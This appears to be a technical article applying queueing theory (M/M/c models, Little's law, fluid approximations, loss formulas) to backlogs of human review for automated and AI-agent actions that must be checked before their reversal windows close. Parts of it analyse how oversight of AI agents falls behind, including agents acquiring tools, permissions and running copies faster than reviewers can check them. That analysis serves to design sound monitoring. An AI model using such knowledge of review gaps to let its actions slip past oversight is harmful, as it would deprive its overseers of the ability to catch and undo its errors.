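# Queueing models of human review backlogs against reversal deadlines

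## After-the-fact review as a queue with deadlines

In after-the-fact review, an automated system acts first and a person checks the action later. Each action waits in a backlog until someone checks it, and many actions have a deadline for reversal. For example, a bank can recall a payment, or an administrator can restore a deleted file, only for a limited time. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, can be used to predict what share of actions reviewers will reach before their deadlines. The prediction depends on how fast actions arrive, whether they arrive evenly or in bursts, how many reviewers there are, how quickly they work, and which action they review next.

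Some of these backlogs are very large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Automated filters choose those 50, so they are presumably among the more worrying cases.

### Checking before and checking after

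An organisation can have a person check a machine's actions before or after they take place. If the check comes first, the system holds a payment, for example, until someone approves it, so slow review makes the payment late. If the check comes afterwards, the payment goes out at once and stands unless someone reverses it in time, so slow review leaves wrong payments in place. A lack of review can let an error take effect only when the check comes afterwards.

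The outcome if nobody acts is what matters here, and the order of events is not a reliable guide to it. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for a few seconds and then sends it unless the user objects, according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*. The check comes before the action, but because the message is sent by default, it belongs with after-the-fact review for queueing purposes. Other actions are reversed by default, such as the blocks on network traffic that expire on their own, listed by Ghanem (2026) in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for automated software security. A mistaken block lapses even if nobody reviews it, so a backlog does little lasting damage.

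Ghanem favours review afterwards where an action has to happen faster than a competent person could judge it, provided that the organisation can undo it within a tolerable time. Ghanem hypothesises that approving every item at high volume would turn into rubber-stamping and catch fewer errors than auditing a sample, but reports no new experiment. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, worry instead that a checkpoint that comes after the payment or the message records consent too late. They went through 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, but a way to recover from a wrong action clearly visible in only 2, though companies may have recovery mechanisms that they do not publish. Much of the disagreement is about how long an action stays reversible and how long it waits before anyone looks at it.

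### How long an action stays reversible

The reversal window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it. Gmail users have 5 seconds by default to undo sending an email, and can extend that to 30 (Google, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). A customer in the United States who sends money abroad can cancel within 30 minutes of paying, unless the recipient has already collected the money (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*). If there is an error in the transfer, the sender has 180 days from the promised delivery date to report it, and the provider then has 90 days to investigate (Appleseed Network, *Remittance Transfers*, 2025).

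Many actions have no reversal window. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents can call by how far someone could undo the result. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 were classed as irreversible, a category that includes disclosure to outsiders and unrecoverable destruction. The labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched the draft and 67 were rated harder to undo. Reviewers can still find a mistake in an irreversible action, but adding staff does not make it possible to undo.

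### Reviewers as servers

In this example, ten reviewers each take six minutes on average to check an action. The example doesn't specify arrival rates or reversal windows because they vary between systems.

The arrivals in this queue are the actions that need review, and the arrival rate λ is the number per hour. The servers are the c reviewers, here 10, and the service time is the length of one review. At six minutes a review, each reviewer completes μ = 10 an hour, so the team's review capacity is cμ = 100 an hour. By default, reviewers take the oldest action first.

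Two ratios describe how hard the team has to work. The load, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the review capacity. The offered load, R, is the arrival rate times the mean review time, which is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy. With 90 actions an hour, ρ = 90/100 = 0.9 and R = 90 × 0.1 = 9, so on average nine of the ten are busy. (A load above 1 is overload, and then the team cannot keep up however it organises itself.)

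The standard model also assumes that actions arrive as a Poisson process, so the chance of an arrival in any very short interval is λ times the interval's length, regardless of what happened before. The number of arrivals in t hours averages λt, with a standard deviation of √(λt). At 90 actions an hour, an average of 9 arrive every six minutes, and 6 or 12 would not be unusual. The model assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a review lasts longer than t hours is e^(−μt). If the mean is six minutes, half the reviews finish within 4.2 minutes and about one in seven takes more than 12.

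This model is called M/M/c, where the first M stands for memoryless arrivals, the second for memoryless review times, and c for the number of reviewers. Memorylessness simplifies the mathematics because an analyst who knows how many actions are in the system need not track how long each review has been running. Real work fits these assumptions less well. Brown, Gans and colleagues, who analysed data from a bank's call centre, used arrival rates that change over time and the lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. The arrival rate at that centre also varied from day to day, which made it hard to forecast. Forecasting errors matter because even a small change in the arrival rate can greatly affect performance. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, cite calculations that show this effect for the arrival rate, the service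 rate and the number of staff, while a small change in callers' patience has relatively little effect.

### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

The plain M/M/c queue has no deadlines, so everyone waits until served. The Swedish engineer Conny Palm added impatience in his work on telephone traffic, which appeared in Swedish in 1946 and in English in 1957. He gave each caller a random patience time. Callers hang up if the offered wait, which is how long someone with unlimited patience would have to hold the line, is longer than their patience time. The idea was slow to reach practice. As late as 2002, Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman observed in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* that the most common staffing models left out callers who give up.

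D. Y. Barrer, a defence analyst in Washington, treated an attacking aircraft as a customer that stays within range of the guns for a limited time. Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012) reprints the passage, which also mentions perishable goods. Barrer's *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (1957) gives every customer the same fixed time limit, lets the clerks pick customers at random, and derives the rate at which customers escape service. An unreviewed action resembles the aircraft more closely than the caller, because its time limit doesn't depend on anyone's patience and its escape is a loss to the people doing the serving.

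Unlike the caller who hangs up or the aircraft that flies off, an expired action stays in the queue. A reviewer who opens it spends six minutes on something that nobody can undo any more, while actions with time left wait behind it. To get the behaviour that Palm and Barrer assumed, the team needs a dropping rule, which removes expired actions from the queue before anyone reviews them.

Queueing theorists describe the deadline with a letter after a plus sign. M/M/c+M has exponentially distributed patience, M/M/c+D has the same fixed limit for everyone, and M/M/c+G allows any distribution. D fits a fixed reversal window. G fits a money transfer that the recipient may collect early, since its window sometimes closes before the 30 minutes are up. Zeltyn and Mandelbaum (2005), in *Call centers with impatient customers*, compared exponential, fixed and uniform patience, all with a mean of two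 minutes, in a centre with 100 agents and one-minute calls. Average waits differed widely, but the share of callers who gave up was almost the same in all three cases, except that fixed patience gave a different result when the load was near 1. Someone estimating how many actions will expire therefore needs only a rough idea of how the windows vary, as long as the average is right and the team is not working close to its capacity.

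### From reversal window to usable window

Reviewers cannot use the whole reversal window for waiting, because the review takes time and so does the reversal. Write w for the reversal window, s for the time the review needs and u for the time it takes to carry out the reversal. The latest useful moment to start a review is then

τ = w − s − u

after the action. This τ is the usable window, and an action whose usable window closes before its review starts has expired. Suppose a transfer has the full 30-minute window, the review takes six minutes and cancelling takes another four. Then τ = 30 − 6 − 4 = 20 minutes. With Gmail's 30 seconds τ is negative, and a reviewer who needs six minutes is too late even with an empty queue.

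Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service*, distinguished two kinds of deadline. Under the first, a customer is lost only if service has not started by the time limit. Under the second, a customer whose total time reaches the limit is lost even during service. A reversal window follows the second, stricter rule, because an unfinished review does not undo anything. Subtracting s and u from the window in advance turns it into a deadline for starting the review, which is easier to calculate with.

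The replacement is exact only if every review takes equally long. If review times are exponential with a mean of six minutes, a review that starts six minutes before the deadline has only a 63% chance of finishing in time. To be 95% sure, the team would have to allow 18 minutes for the review, which would shrink the usable window in the transfer example from 20 minutes to 8. The choice of allowance depends on how much risk the team will accept for reviews that start near the end of the window. Reviews that start early have time to spare and rarely miss the deadline.

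### Little's law

In almost any queue, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait (Little's law, L = λW).

L = λW follows from adding up the total waiting time in two ways. Over a long period of T hours, λT actions arrive and each waits W hours on average, for a total of λTW hours. The backlog averages L actions, so it adds L hours of waiting every hour, or LT in total. Apart from the few actions still waiting at either end of the period, the two totals have to agree, so L = λW. The argument doesn't depend on the order of review or the distribution of review times, but it does require that the backlog not grow without limit. If the team drops expired actions, W has to include the time they spent waiting.

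A manager can calculate the average wait from the arrival rate and the average backlog, without timing reviews. If 90 actions arrive per hour and the backlog averages 45, the average wait is 45/90 of an hour, or 30 minutes.

The average wait does not determine how many actions meet their deadline. With an average of 30 minutes, every action could wait exactly 30 minutes, or review could start immediately for half of them and after an hour for the rest. If the usable window is 20 minutes, reviewers reach no actions in time in the first case and half of them in the second.

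### Coverage and the share of errors undone

Coverage is the share of actions whose review starts within the usable window. In Palm's terms, it is the probability that the offered wait is at most τ. If the team drops expired actions, coverage equals one minus the share of callers who hang up in the corresponding call-centre model. Coverage has an advantage over the average wait of reviewed actions because it also counts the actions nobody reached. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out that a call centre which averages only over the callers it serves would score best by always answering the most recent caller first, which they take as a sign that the measure is distorted.

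An organisation ultimately cares about errors, and reaching an erroneous action in time does not yet undo it. The reviewer has to recognise the error and the reversal has to succeed. By the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities,

share of errors undone = coverage of erroneous actions × chance that a review catches the error × chance that the reversal works.

The catch rate here is the share of erroneous actions reviewed in time that reviewers recognise as errors, and the reversal rate is the share of those recognised errors that they successfully undo. Suppose, for illustration, that coverage is 0.90, the catch rate is 0.80 and the reversal rate is 0.95. Out of 1,000 erroneous actions, reviewers reach 900 in time, recognise 720 as wrong and undo 684, leaving 316 in place. Perfect coverage would raise the number undone only to 760, because reviewers would still miss some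 errors and some reversals would still fail.

The formula uses the coverage of erroneous actions. This equals overall coverage if an action's wait is unrelated to whether it is wrong, but differs if a detector moves suspicious actions to the front of the queue or if errors tend to arrive together when reviewers are already busy.

Queueing theory gives the coverage but not the catch rate. A team can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the real work and counting how many the reviewers find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this as one of its controls for groups of AI agents. The length of a review affects both coverage and the catch rate. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, reviewers find more errors when they spend longer on an item, but each extra minute finds fewer than the last and delays the items behind it. If the ten reviewers took eight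 minutes per action instead of six, their capacity would fall from 100 actions an hour to 75.

The chance that a reversal works can fall well before the window closes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else make a later change, and then restored the saved copy. In all eight trials with a later change, the restored copy erased the other person's work. A method that merges the versions saved the later work in the four trials where the edits were in separate paragraphs, but where both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The longer an action stands, the more other people are likely to have built on it. Two reviews that start inside the usable window may therefore differ in value, and a single cut-off at τ overstates the value of the later one.

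## When actions arrive faster than they can be reviewed

Coverage depends first on whether reviewers can keep up. When actions arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog grows while the imbalance lasts, and eventually the wait exceeds any usable reversal window. Simple arithmetic predicts when reviewers will miss their first deadline, what share of later actions they can still reach in time, and how long the queue will take to recover.

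### The backlog recursion

Suppose a manager counts the backlog once an hour. Write B_t for the number of actions waiting at the start of hour t, A_t for the number that arrive during that hour, and C for the number the team can review in an hour (cμ, or 100 for the ten reviewers). The next count is then

B_{t+1} = max(0, B_t + A_t − C).

The maximum is there because reviewers cannot check actions that have not happened yet. If 30 actions are waiting and 60 arrive, the team clears all 90 and has time for ten more, but it cannot save those ten reviews for a busier hour. If 150 arrive instead, the backlog rises from 30 to 80.

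The larger of zero and a number is never less than the number itself, so the backlog changes by at least A_t − C every hour. Adding this up over t hours gives

B_t ≥ B_0 + (total arrivals in t hours) − Ct.

Over a long period the arrivals total about λt, so the right-hand side grows like (λ − C)t. If ρ is above 1, λ is greater than C and the backlog eventually exceeds any limit, whatever order the actions are reviewed in.

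*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proves the same result for patent offices, courts and journals that receive AI-assisted submissions. Naito measures the backlog in hours of review time, so the proof also covers queues where some submissions take far longer than others. The counterpart to this result is that if arrivals never exceed capacity by more than a fixed total over any run of consecutive periods, the backlog never exceeds its starting level plus that total.

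With random arrivals, the backlog settles into a stable pattern only if ρ is below 1. At exactly 1, the team has no spare capacity to make up for time spent idle in quiet hours, so the backlog grows slowly. For the ten reviewers with 100 arrivals an hour, it would average about 360 actions after 1,000 hours and twice that after 4,000.

### The same recursion for AI activity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, apply this recursion to organisations of AI agents that can acquire new tools, permissions and running copies. Arrivals include each high-risk action in the outside world and each such acquisition, which needs review even if the agents have not yet used what they acquired. If more items arrive per step on average than reviewers can handle, the expected backlog and the delay before review grow without bound. As remedies, they propose slowing the expansion or adding review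 capacity.

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest modelling arrivals as a weighted sum of the growth in the agents' capabilities and the number of high-risk actions. A team would estimate the weights from incident reports, near misses, staged attacks and measured review delays. Romanchuk and Bondar give no estimates, so a team can use the model to decide what to measure, but the model doesn't predict how soon any particular team would fall behind.

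Their main text also gives a second version of the condition, in which risk must not grow faster than review capacity does. Taken literally, this would bar a team of constant size from allowing any expansion, but the recursion shows that such a team can handle a steady stream of expansions up to its capacity. The version that compares arrivals with capacity is therefore sounder.

Neither version contains a deadline. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents while they run, adds one by comparing the expected wait for a human decision with the time during which the action is still reversible. According to the paper, the expected wait diverges once the load reaches 1, but it can also be too long at lower loads.

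### How a team becomes overloaded

A team that keeps up today may not do so for long if arrivals grow. With constant capacity and arrivals that grow by a fraction g each year, Naito's model puts the time until overload at

ln(capacity ÷ current arrival rate) ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

If actions start at 90 an hour and grow 30% a year, the ten reviewers would become overloaded in just under five months. Doubling the team would delay the overload by another 2.6 years.

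Arrivals can also jump. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A similar jump would raise a review team's load from 0.9 to about 2.4. A one-month surge and a lasting rise call for different responses, but the backlog grows the same way for the first few days.

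### The fluid approximation

The fluid approximation replaces random arrivals and reviews with steady flows, like water that runs into a tank at one rate and drains at another. As long as there is a backlog,

B(t) = B(0) + (λ − cμ)t.

Suppose 150 actions an hour now arrive at the ten reviewers, who can together review 100 an hour, so ρ = 1.5. Each action has a usable window of 24 hours, the team works around the clock in first-come order, and the queue starts empty. The backlog grows by 50 actions an hour, so an action that arrives at hour t has 50t others ahead of it and waits 50t/100 = t/2 hours.

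An action taken at hour 10 waits five hours and one taken at hour 40 waits 20. At hour 48 the wait reaches 24 hours, and anything taken later waits past its window. In general, the first action to miss is the one taken at

τ ÷ (ρ − 1),

which here is 24/0.5 = 48 hours after the overload began.

However, reviewers don't miss any deadlines until after hour 72, because they reach an action taken at hour 48 just as its 24-hour window closes. Between hours 48 and 72, every review starts on time, but 3,600 new actions join a queue that is already too long for reviewers to reach them before their windows close. A manager who watches only for expired actions would notice the problem a day late. By dividing the backlog by the hourly review capacity, the manager could have calculated the newest action's wait and seen the problem at hour 48.

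Randomness changes these times only a little. If arrivals and reviews vary as in the M/M/c model, the backlog at hour 48 has a standard deviation of about 110 around its mean of 2,400, which shifts the turning point by roughly two hours either way. Zhang (2018), in *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment*, proves that queues with impatient customers approach their fluid model as the number of servers grows. The fluid approximation is less accurate when the load is within about 5% of 1, which for this team means 95 to 105 arrivals an hour, far from the 150 in the example.

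### Keeping expired actions and dropping them

Suppose first that expired actions stay in the queue. From hour 72 on, the oldest waiting action has always passed its reversal deadline, and reviewers take it next because they work in order of arrival. They still complete 100 reviews an hour, but every review starts too late, so coverage of actions taken after hour 48 is zero.

Even a small overload can cause the collapse. With 110 arrivals an hour, the team can review ten out of every eleven actions, yet after ten days the wait reaches 24 hours and new actions start to miss their reversal windows. Computer systems can have the same problem. *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, warns that long backlogs can leave a system working on stale requests that the client has already given up on.

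If the team drops expired actions, the first 72 hours are unchanged. After that, of the 150 actions that near the end of their window each hour, reviewers start on 100 just in time, and the other 50 expire and leave the queue. The backlog stops growing at 3,600, which is 24 hours of arrivals, and coverage settles at 100/150, or about 67%.

Decreusefond and Moyal derive this behaviour rigorously for a single server in *Fluid Limit of a Heavily Loaded EDF Queue with Impatient Customers*. Their queue follows earliest-deadline order, which is the same as first-come order when every window has the same length. In their fluid limit, the queue grows to λτ and stays there, and customers are then lost at a rate equal to arrivals minus capacity. An initial backlog makes the first loss happen sooner. If 600 fresh actions were already waiting when the overload began, the ten reviewers would miss their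 first deadline at hour 60 instead of hour 72.

Real windows may differ from one action to the next. Let F(w) be the share of actions whose usable window is shorter than w hours. With dropping and first-come order, Zhang's fluid model settles at the wait w for which

F(w) = (ρ − 1)/ρ.

The right-hand side is the share of arrivals that the team has no capacity to review. The wait, w, rises until that share expires before review. If the windows are spread evenly between 0 and 48 hours, w is 16 hours. If they are exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 hours, w is 9.7 hours. Coverage is 67% in both cases, the same as with a fixed window.

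Dropping therefore gives the queue a stable long-run state even in overload, but some formulas for impatient customers do not apply there. One of them uses the waiting times in an otherwise identical queue without deadlines to calculate the share of customers lost, and those waiting times do not stabilize when the load is above 1. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Extension of the loss probability formula to an overloaded queue*, derived a version that works at any load for a single server whose customers arrive in batches.

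The usual productivity figures are the same whether a team keeps expired actions in its queue or drops them. In both cases, ten reviewers are always busy and complete 100 reviews an hour. But with the catch rate of 0.80 and the reversal rate of 0.95 used earlier, the team that drops expired actions undoes about 507 of every 1,000 errors, while the team that keeps them undoes none.

Even the 507 may be optimistic, because in first-come order with dropping, nearly every review during lasting overload starts near the end of its window. At that point, a reversal is more likely to collide with later work, and a slow review is more likely to overrun the window.

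### Why no order of review can beat 1/ρ

No order of review can exceed 67% if the overload lasts and review times do not depend on the action. This follows from counting the reviews that all the actions arriving during T hours could possibly receive in time.

1. About λT actions arrive.
2. A review counts towards coverage only if it starts within τ hours of the action, so every review that counts starts before hour T + τ.
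3. Up to that time, c reviewers have at most c(T + τ) hours to spend. Each review takes 1/μ hours on average whichever action they choose, so they can finish about cμ(T + τ) reviews. At most c more have started but not finished.
4. Coverage is therefore at most [cμ(T + τ) + c] ÷ λT.

As T grows, τ and the single c in the numerator matter less, and the bound approaches cμ/λ, which is 1/ρ. The law of large numbers justifies the word "about" in the first and third steps.

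Dividing the team's time among the arriving actions gives the same bound. Ten reviewers work a combined 600 minutes an hour, which is four minutes for each of 150 actions. A review takes six minutes, so the team can review at most two-thirds of the actions. Naito uses the same ratio of available to required review time and points out that a team can also fall short by reviewing every action less thoroughly.

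Any rule that keeps all reviewers busy and never gives them an expired action reaches the ceiling in the long run. Choosing between newest-first and earliest-deadline order can change which actions reviewers reach and how soon, but not how many they reach in the long run.

A longer window doesn't raise the ceiling either. It appears in the bound only through τ/T, which shrinks as the overload continues. With a 48-hour window, the first action to miss its deadline would be taken at hour 96, so the first missed deadline would come at hour 144 instead of hour 72. After that, coverage with dropping would settle at the same 67%, with 7,200 actions waiting instead of 3,600. Extending the window is worthwhile if the overload will end before the extra time runs out, but if the overload is permanent, losses still occur and the extension only delays when they begin.

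The effect of the load is much larger, as the fluid model shows for the ten reviewers and a 24-hour window:

| Arrivals per hour | Load | First action to miss is taken at | First missed deadline | Long-run coverage with dropping | Long-run coverage without dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.1 | hour 240 | hour 264 | 91% | 0% |
| 125 | 1.25 | hour 96 | hour 120 | 80% | 0% |
| 150 | 1.5 | hour 48 | hour 72 | 67% | 0% |
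| 200 | 2 | hour 24 | hour 48 | 50% | 0% |

Reviewers can exceed the ceiling if they know in advance which reviews will be quick. *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers* (2021) uses a more general bound, in which the share of customers served times their mean service time cannot exceed the server time available per arrival. Choosing short jobs lowers that mean, so a larger share of customers can be served.

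Suppose half of the 150 actions take three minutes to review and the other half take nine, so the mean is still six. If the team reviews all the quick ones first, it needs 225 of its 600 minutes each hour for them and has 375 left, which is enough for about 42 of the 75 slow ones. This order raises coverage from 67% to 78%.

Even though the team reviews more actions, it could undo fewer mistakes if complicated actions are more often wrong. It now reviews 100% of the quick actions but only 56% of the slow ones.

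### Recovery after the overload ends

If arrivals fall to 80 an hour at hour 72, when 3,600 actions are waiting, the load drops to 0.8 and the team can review 20 more actions an hour than arrive. If the team reviews every action in order of arrival, the backlog takes 3,600/20 = 180 hours to clear, until hour 252.

Coverage of new actions recovers before the backlog clears, because a new action can be reviewed in time once the backlog is below 24 hours' work, or 2,400 actions. The team reaches that threshold (3,600 − 2,400)/20 = 60 hours after the load falls below 1. Every new action still misses its window until hour 132.

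In this example, most of the actions that expire before review are taken after the overload ends. Of the 8,400 that expire, 3,600 are taken between hours 48 and 72, and 4,800 during the next 60 hours. The time until new actions are again reviewed within their window and the time to clear the backlog are both inversely proportional to spare review capacity. If arrivals fell only to 95 an hour, new actions would miss their window for ten days after the overload, and the backlog would take 30 days to clear.

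With dropping, actions taken before hour 72 continue to reach the end of their window at 150 an hour until hour 96. Of these, 50 an hour expire unreviewed, for a total of 1,200. Every action taken after hour 72 gets reviewed in time. At hour 96 the queue holds 1,920 actions, none of them expired, and the team empties the queue by hour 192.

A manager who discovers the problem late can still get most of this benefit. Suppose the overload continues and nobody drops anything until hour 120. By then 6,000 actions are waiting, and 2,400 of them have expired. Removing those 2,400 leaves only actions that reviewers can still reach in time. If the team then keeps dropping expired actions, coverage returns to 67% at once, with no extra reviewers.

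### What dropping costs

An action may still deserve a review after its reversal deadline has passed, because the organisation may be able to compensate the person affected. A customer who can no longer cancel a money transfer, for example, still has months to report an error in it.

A late review can also prevent the next mistake. *SARC* includes a check that runs after an action has finished and before the agent takes its next step, so it can still prevent the next action. A human review that comes two days late is similarly useful if it reveals a fault that the system is still repeating. The calibration that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend also depends on someone having examined past incidents and near misses, some of which will be among the expired actions.

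*SARC* treats a pending action as refused if the reviewer doesn't answer in time, which is possible because the system is still holding the action. But an action that has already been taken stands once its reversal window closes, so dropping it from the queue unreviewed has the same effect as approving it. The organisation should at least record that nobody reviewed it.

A team can meet most of these concerns by moving expired actions to a second list instead of deleting them, and reviewing that list only when the main queue is empty. In the recovery example, the second list holds 1,200 actions when the main queue clears at hour 192. At 20 spare reviews an hour, the team finishes them 60 hours later, at hour 252. It would have reviewed the same actions by the same hour if it had dropped nothing from the main queue, but 7,200 fewer of them would have been reviewed in time.

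In permanent overload the team never gets to the second list, because the main queue always contains an action with time left. Each review of an expired action therefore replaces a timely one, and the team has to decide how many timely reviews to give up. Reserving one review in a hundred for a random sample of expired actions would lower coverage from 66.7% to 66.0% and provide about 720 late reviews a month. If 2% of the expired actions were wrong, the team could use a sample of that size to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, and so learn roughly how many mistakes the organisation is letting stand.

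## Missed deadlines when reviewers keep up on average

A team whose load is below 1 has time to review every action, so the ceiling of 1/ρ does not limit its coverage. It still misses deadlines because actions arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. The number it misses depends on its spare capacity, the length of the usable window, and whether it drops expired actions.

Suppose 95 actions an hour reach the ten reviewers, who together can review 100 an hour. The load is 0.95 and the offered load is 9.5, so an average of 9.5 reviewers are busy. The actions are money transfers that the customer can cancel within 30 minutes. The team allows 11 minutes for the review, which is enough for 84% of reviews, and four minutes for the cancellation. That leaves a usable window of 15 minutes.

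### Why a queue forms below capacity

If an action arrived exactly every 38 seconds and every review took exactly six minutes, no action would wait. Each reviewer would take every tenth action, finish it in 360 seconds and have 20 seconds to spare before the next one.

Poisson arrivals bunch together. At a rate of 95 an hour, more than 100 actions arrive in about 28% of hours. Ten reviewers who stay busy for a whole hour complete 100 reviews on average, but review times vary too, so the standard deviation is 10. While everyone is busy, the backlog shrinks by an average of five actions an hour, with a standard deviation of 14. It grows in about a third of such hours, and unused capacity in quiet hours doesn't make up for this.

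### The chance that an action waits

The probability that an arriving action finds every reviewer busy is called the Erlang C probability, after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang. Here, C denotes this probability, and cμ always denotes the team's hourly capacity. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on servers that run language models, includes a short derivation.

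Let p_n be the share of time during which n actions are in the system, including those under review. Over a long period, the number in the system rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. The rises happen at rate λp_n, and the falls at rate μp_{n+1} times the number of busy reviewers. Setting these rates equal gives p_{n+1} in terms of p_n. While some reviewers are free, p_n is proportional to Rⁿ/n!. Once all c are busy, p_{n+1} is ρ times p_n.

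An action has to wait if at least c others are already there. Adding up the probabilities gives

C = A ÷ (S + A),

where S = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1)/(c−1)! represents the states with a free reviewer, and A = R^c ÷ [c!(1 − ρ)] represents the states with none. For the ten reviewers, S is about 6,971 and A about 32,999, so C = 32,999/39,970, or 0.83. Although half a reviewer is free on average, five out of six actions arrive to find nobody free.

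The formula gives the share of time during which all reviewers are busy. This is also the share of actions that wait, because Poisson arrivals are equivalent to sampling the queue at random times (Jouini and Dallery, 2007, *Stationary Delays for a Two-Class Priority Queue with Impatient Customers*). If actions tended to arrive when reviewers were already busy, more of them would wait.

### The tail of the wait

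Write W for an action's wait. The probability that it exceeds t hours is

P(W > t) = C·e^(−(cμ−λ)t).

The exponent contains the team's spare capacity, cμ − λ, which here is five reviews an hour. This is because, for an action that has to wait, each extra place in the queue is ρ times as likely as the one before. So whenever a reviewer finishes, the action has a 1 − ρ chance of being next, no matter how long it has waited. Together the reviewers finish cμ reviews an hour, so waits end at the rate cμ(1 − ρ), which equals cμ − λ.

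An action that must wait therefore waits 1/(cμ − λ) hours on average, or 12 minutes. The mean wait is C/(cμ − λ) hours, or 9.9 minutes, when actions whose review starts immediately are included. By Little's law, the backlog averages about 16 actions.

For the 15-minute window, t is a quarter of an hour, and

P(W > 15 minutes) = 0.826 × e^(−1.25) = 0.237.

If the team reviews every action, including expired ones, it misses the window for about 24% of actions. Half of all actions wait less than six minutes, but 7% wait more than half an hour.

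*The M/M_D/c queue with dependent servers* (2026) proves that the tail stays exponential even when reviewers' completions are linked, although it falls at a different rate. If each queue length is r times as likely as the length one shorter, the tail of the waiting time falls at the rate λ(1 − r)/r. Independent reviewers have r = ρ, which again gives five an hour. If dependence raised r from 0.95 to 0.97, the average wait among actions that have to wait would rise from 12 minutes to 20. A team can estimate r from its own backlog counts, without knowing how its reviewers affect one another.

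### The loss formula for a fixed window

Dropping changes the result a great deal. Boots and Tijms (1999), in *A Multiserver Queueing System with Impatient Customers*, give a simple expression for the share of customers lost when everyone leaves after the same fixed time. Write P for the share of actions that would wait past τ if the team dropped nothing, which is 0.237 here. With dropping, the share that expires unreviewed is

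loss = (1 − ρ)P ÷ (1 − ρP).

In the example, the share of actions that miss their deadline is 0.05 × 0.237 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.237), or 1.5%. Removing about three expired actions every two hours raises the team's coverage from 76% to 98.5%.

The result is older than the 1999 paper. *On the M(n)/M(m)/s Queue with impatient Calls* (Brandt and Brandt, 1997) traces the single-server case to Barrer and an explicit solution for many servers to a book by Gnedenko and Kovalenko, first published in Russian in 1966. Boots and Tijms also wrote a companion paper, *An M/M/c queue with impatient customers* (1999), which derives the formula by a probabilistic argument.

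One way to derive it is from the offered wait in Palm's model. *Internet Supplement to Call centers with impatient customers* (Zeltyn and Mandelbaum, 2005) summarises the exact distribution of the offered wait for any pattern of deadlines. The derivation below is for a fixed window.

1. As long as the offered wait is below τ, the queue follows the same rules with and without dropping. Dropping therefore multiplies the probability of every state below τ by the same factor, k.
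2. Without dropping, the probability density of the wait falls at the rate cμ − λ. The total probability beyond τ is P, so the density at τ is (cμ − λ)P. With dropping, it is k(cμ − λ)P.
3. Beyond τ, new actions add nothing to the reviewers' work, because they will expire before anyone reaches them. The density falls at the full rate cμ, and the total probability beyond τ is k(cμ − λ)P/cμ, which equals k(1 − ρ)P.
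4. All the probabilities have to add up to 1, so k(1 − P) + k(1 − ρ)P = 1 and k = 1/(1 − ρP).

The loss is the probability from the third step with this value of k. The third step would also hold if actions that were bound to expire never joined the queue. Brandt and Brandt mention such a queue, in which callers who can calculate their wait hang up at once if it is too long. The reviewers do the same work in both cases, and only the number of waiting actions differs.

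### Why dropping a few actions saves so many

If no actions are dropped from the queue, a wait that passes the 15-minute limit exceeds it by 12 minutes on average, which leaves about 20 more actions in the queue than the team can reach in time. The team can review only five more actions an hour than arrive, so it needs four hours on average to clear the excess. Another 380 actions arrive in that time, and nearly all of them are late too.

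When the team skips actions, the excess averages only 36 seconds, or about one action. Each skipped action lets the team reach 14 or 15 others in time.

Dropping reduces missed deadlines by a factor of P divided by the loss, which equals (1 − ρP)/(1 − ρ). When few actions would miss the window even without dropping, this factor is close to 1/(1 − ρ), or about 5 at a load of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9.

### Conditions behind the 1.5%

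The calculation assumes first-come order, Poisson arrivals, exponential review times and a deadline for starting the review. It also assumes that software removes expired actions immediately. If reviewers have to open an action to see that it has expired, dropping expired actions saves less time.

The assumption about review times is the easiest to relax. Boots and Tijms describe their formula as exact for exponential service times and an excellent heuristic for others, provided that P comes from a queue with those same service times. De Kok and Tijms (1985), in *A queueing system with impatient customers*, had already found exact and approximate results for a single server with any distribution of service times. For larger teams, He, Zhang and Ye (2017), in *An M/PH/K queue with constant impatient time*, developed an exact algorithm that can handle up to 100 servers. Their service times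 consist of a series of exponential phases, which can approximate many other distributions. Swensen (2023), in *Remaining Loads in a PH/M/c Queue with Impatient Customers*, relaxes the assumption of Poisson arrivals by solving the fixed-window queue for a wider class of arrival patterns.

Counting only the transfers that expire before review understates the missed deadlines. Reviewers have to finish within 26 minutes of the transfer to leave four minutes for the cancellation. With dropping, 1.5% of transfers expire before review, and another 3.8% get a review that starts within the usable window but finishes too late. The team therefore misses the deadline for 5.3% of transfers, more than three times the share that the loss formula gives.

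### The mean-wait test in *SARC*

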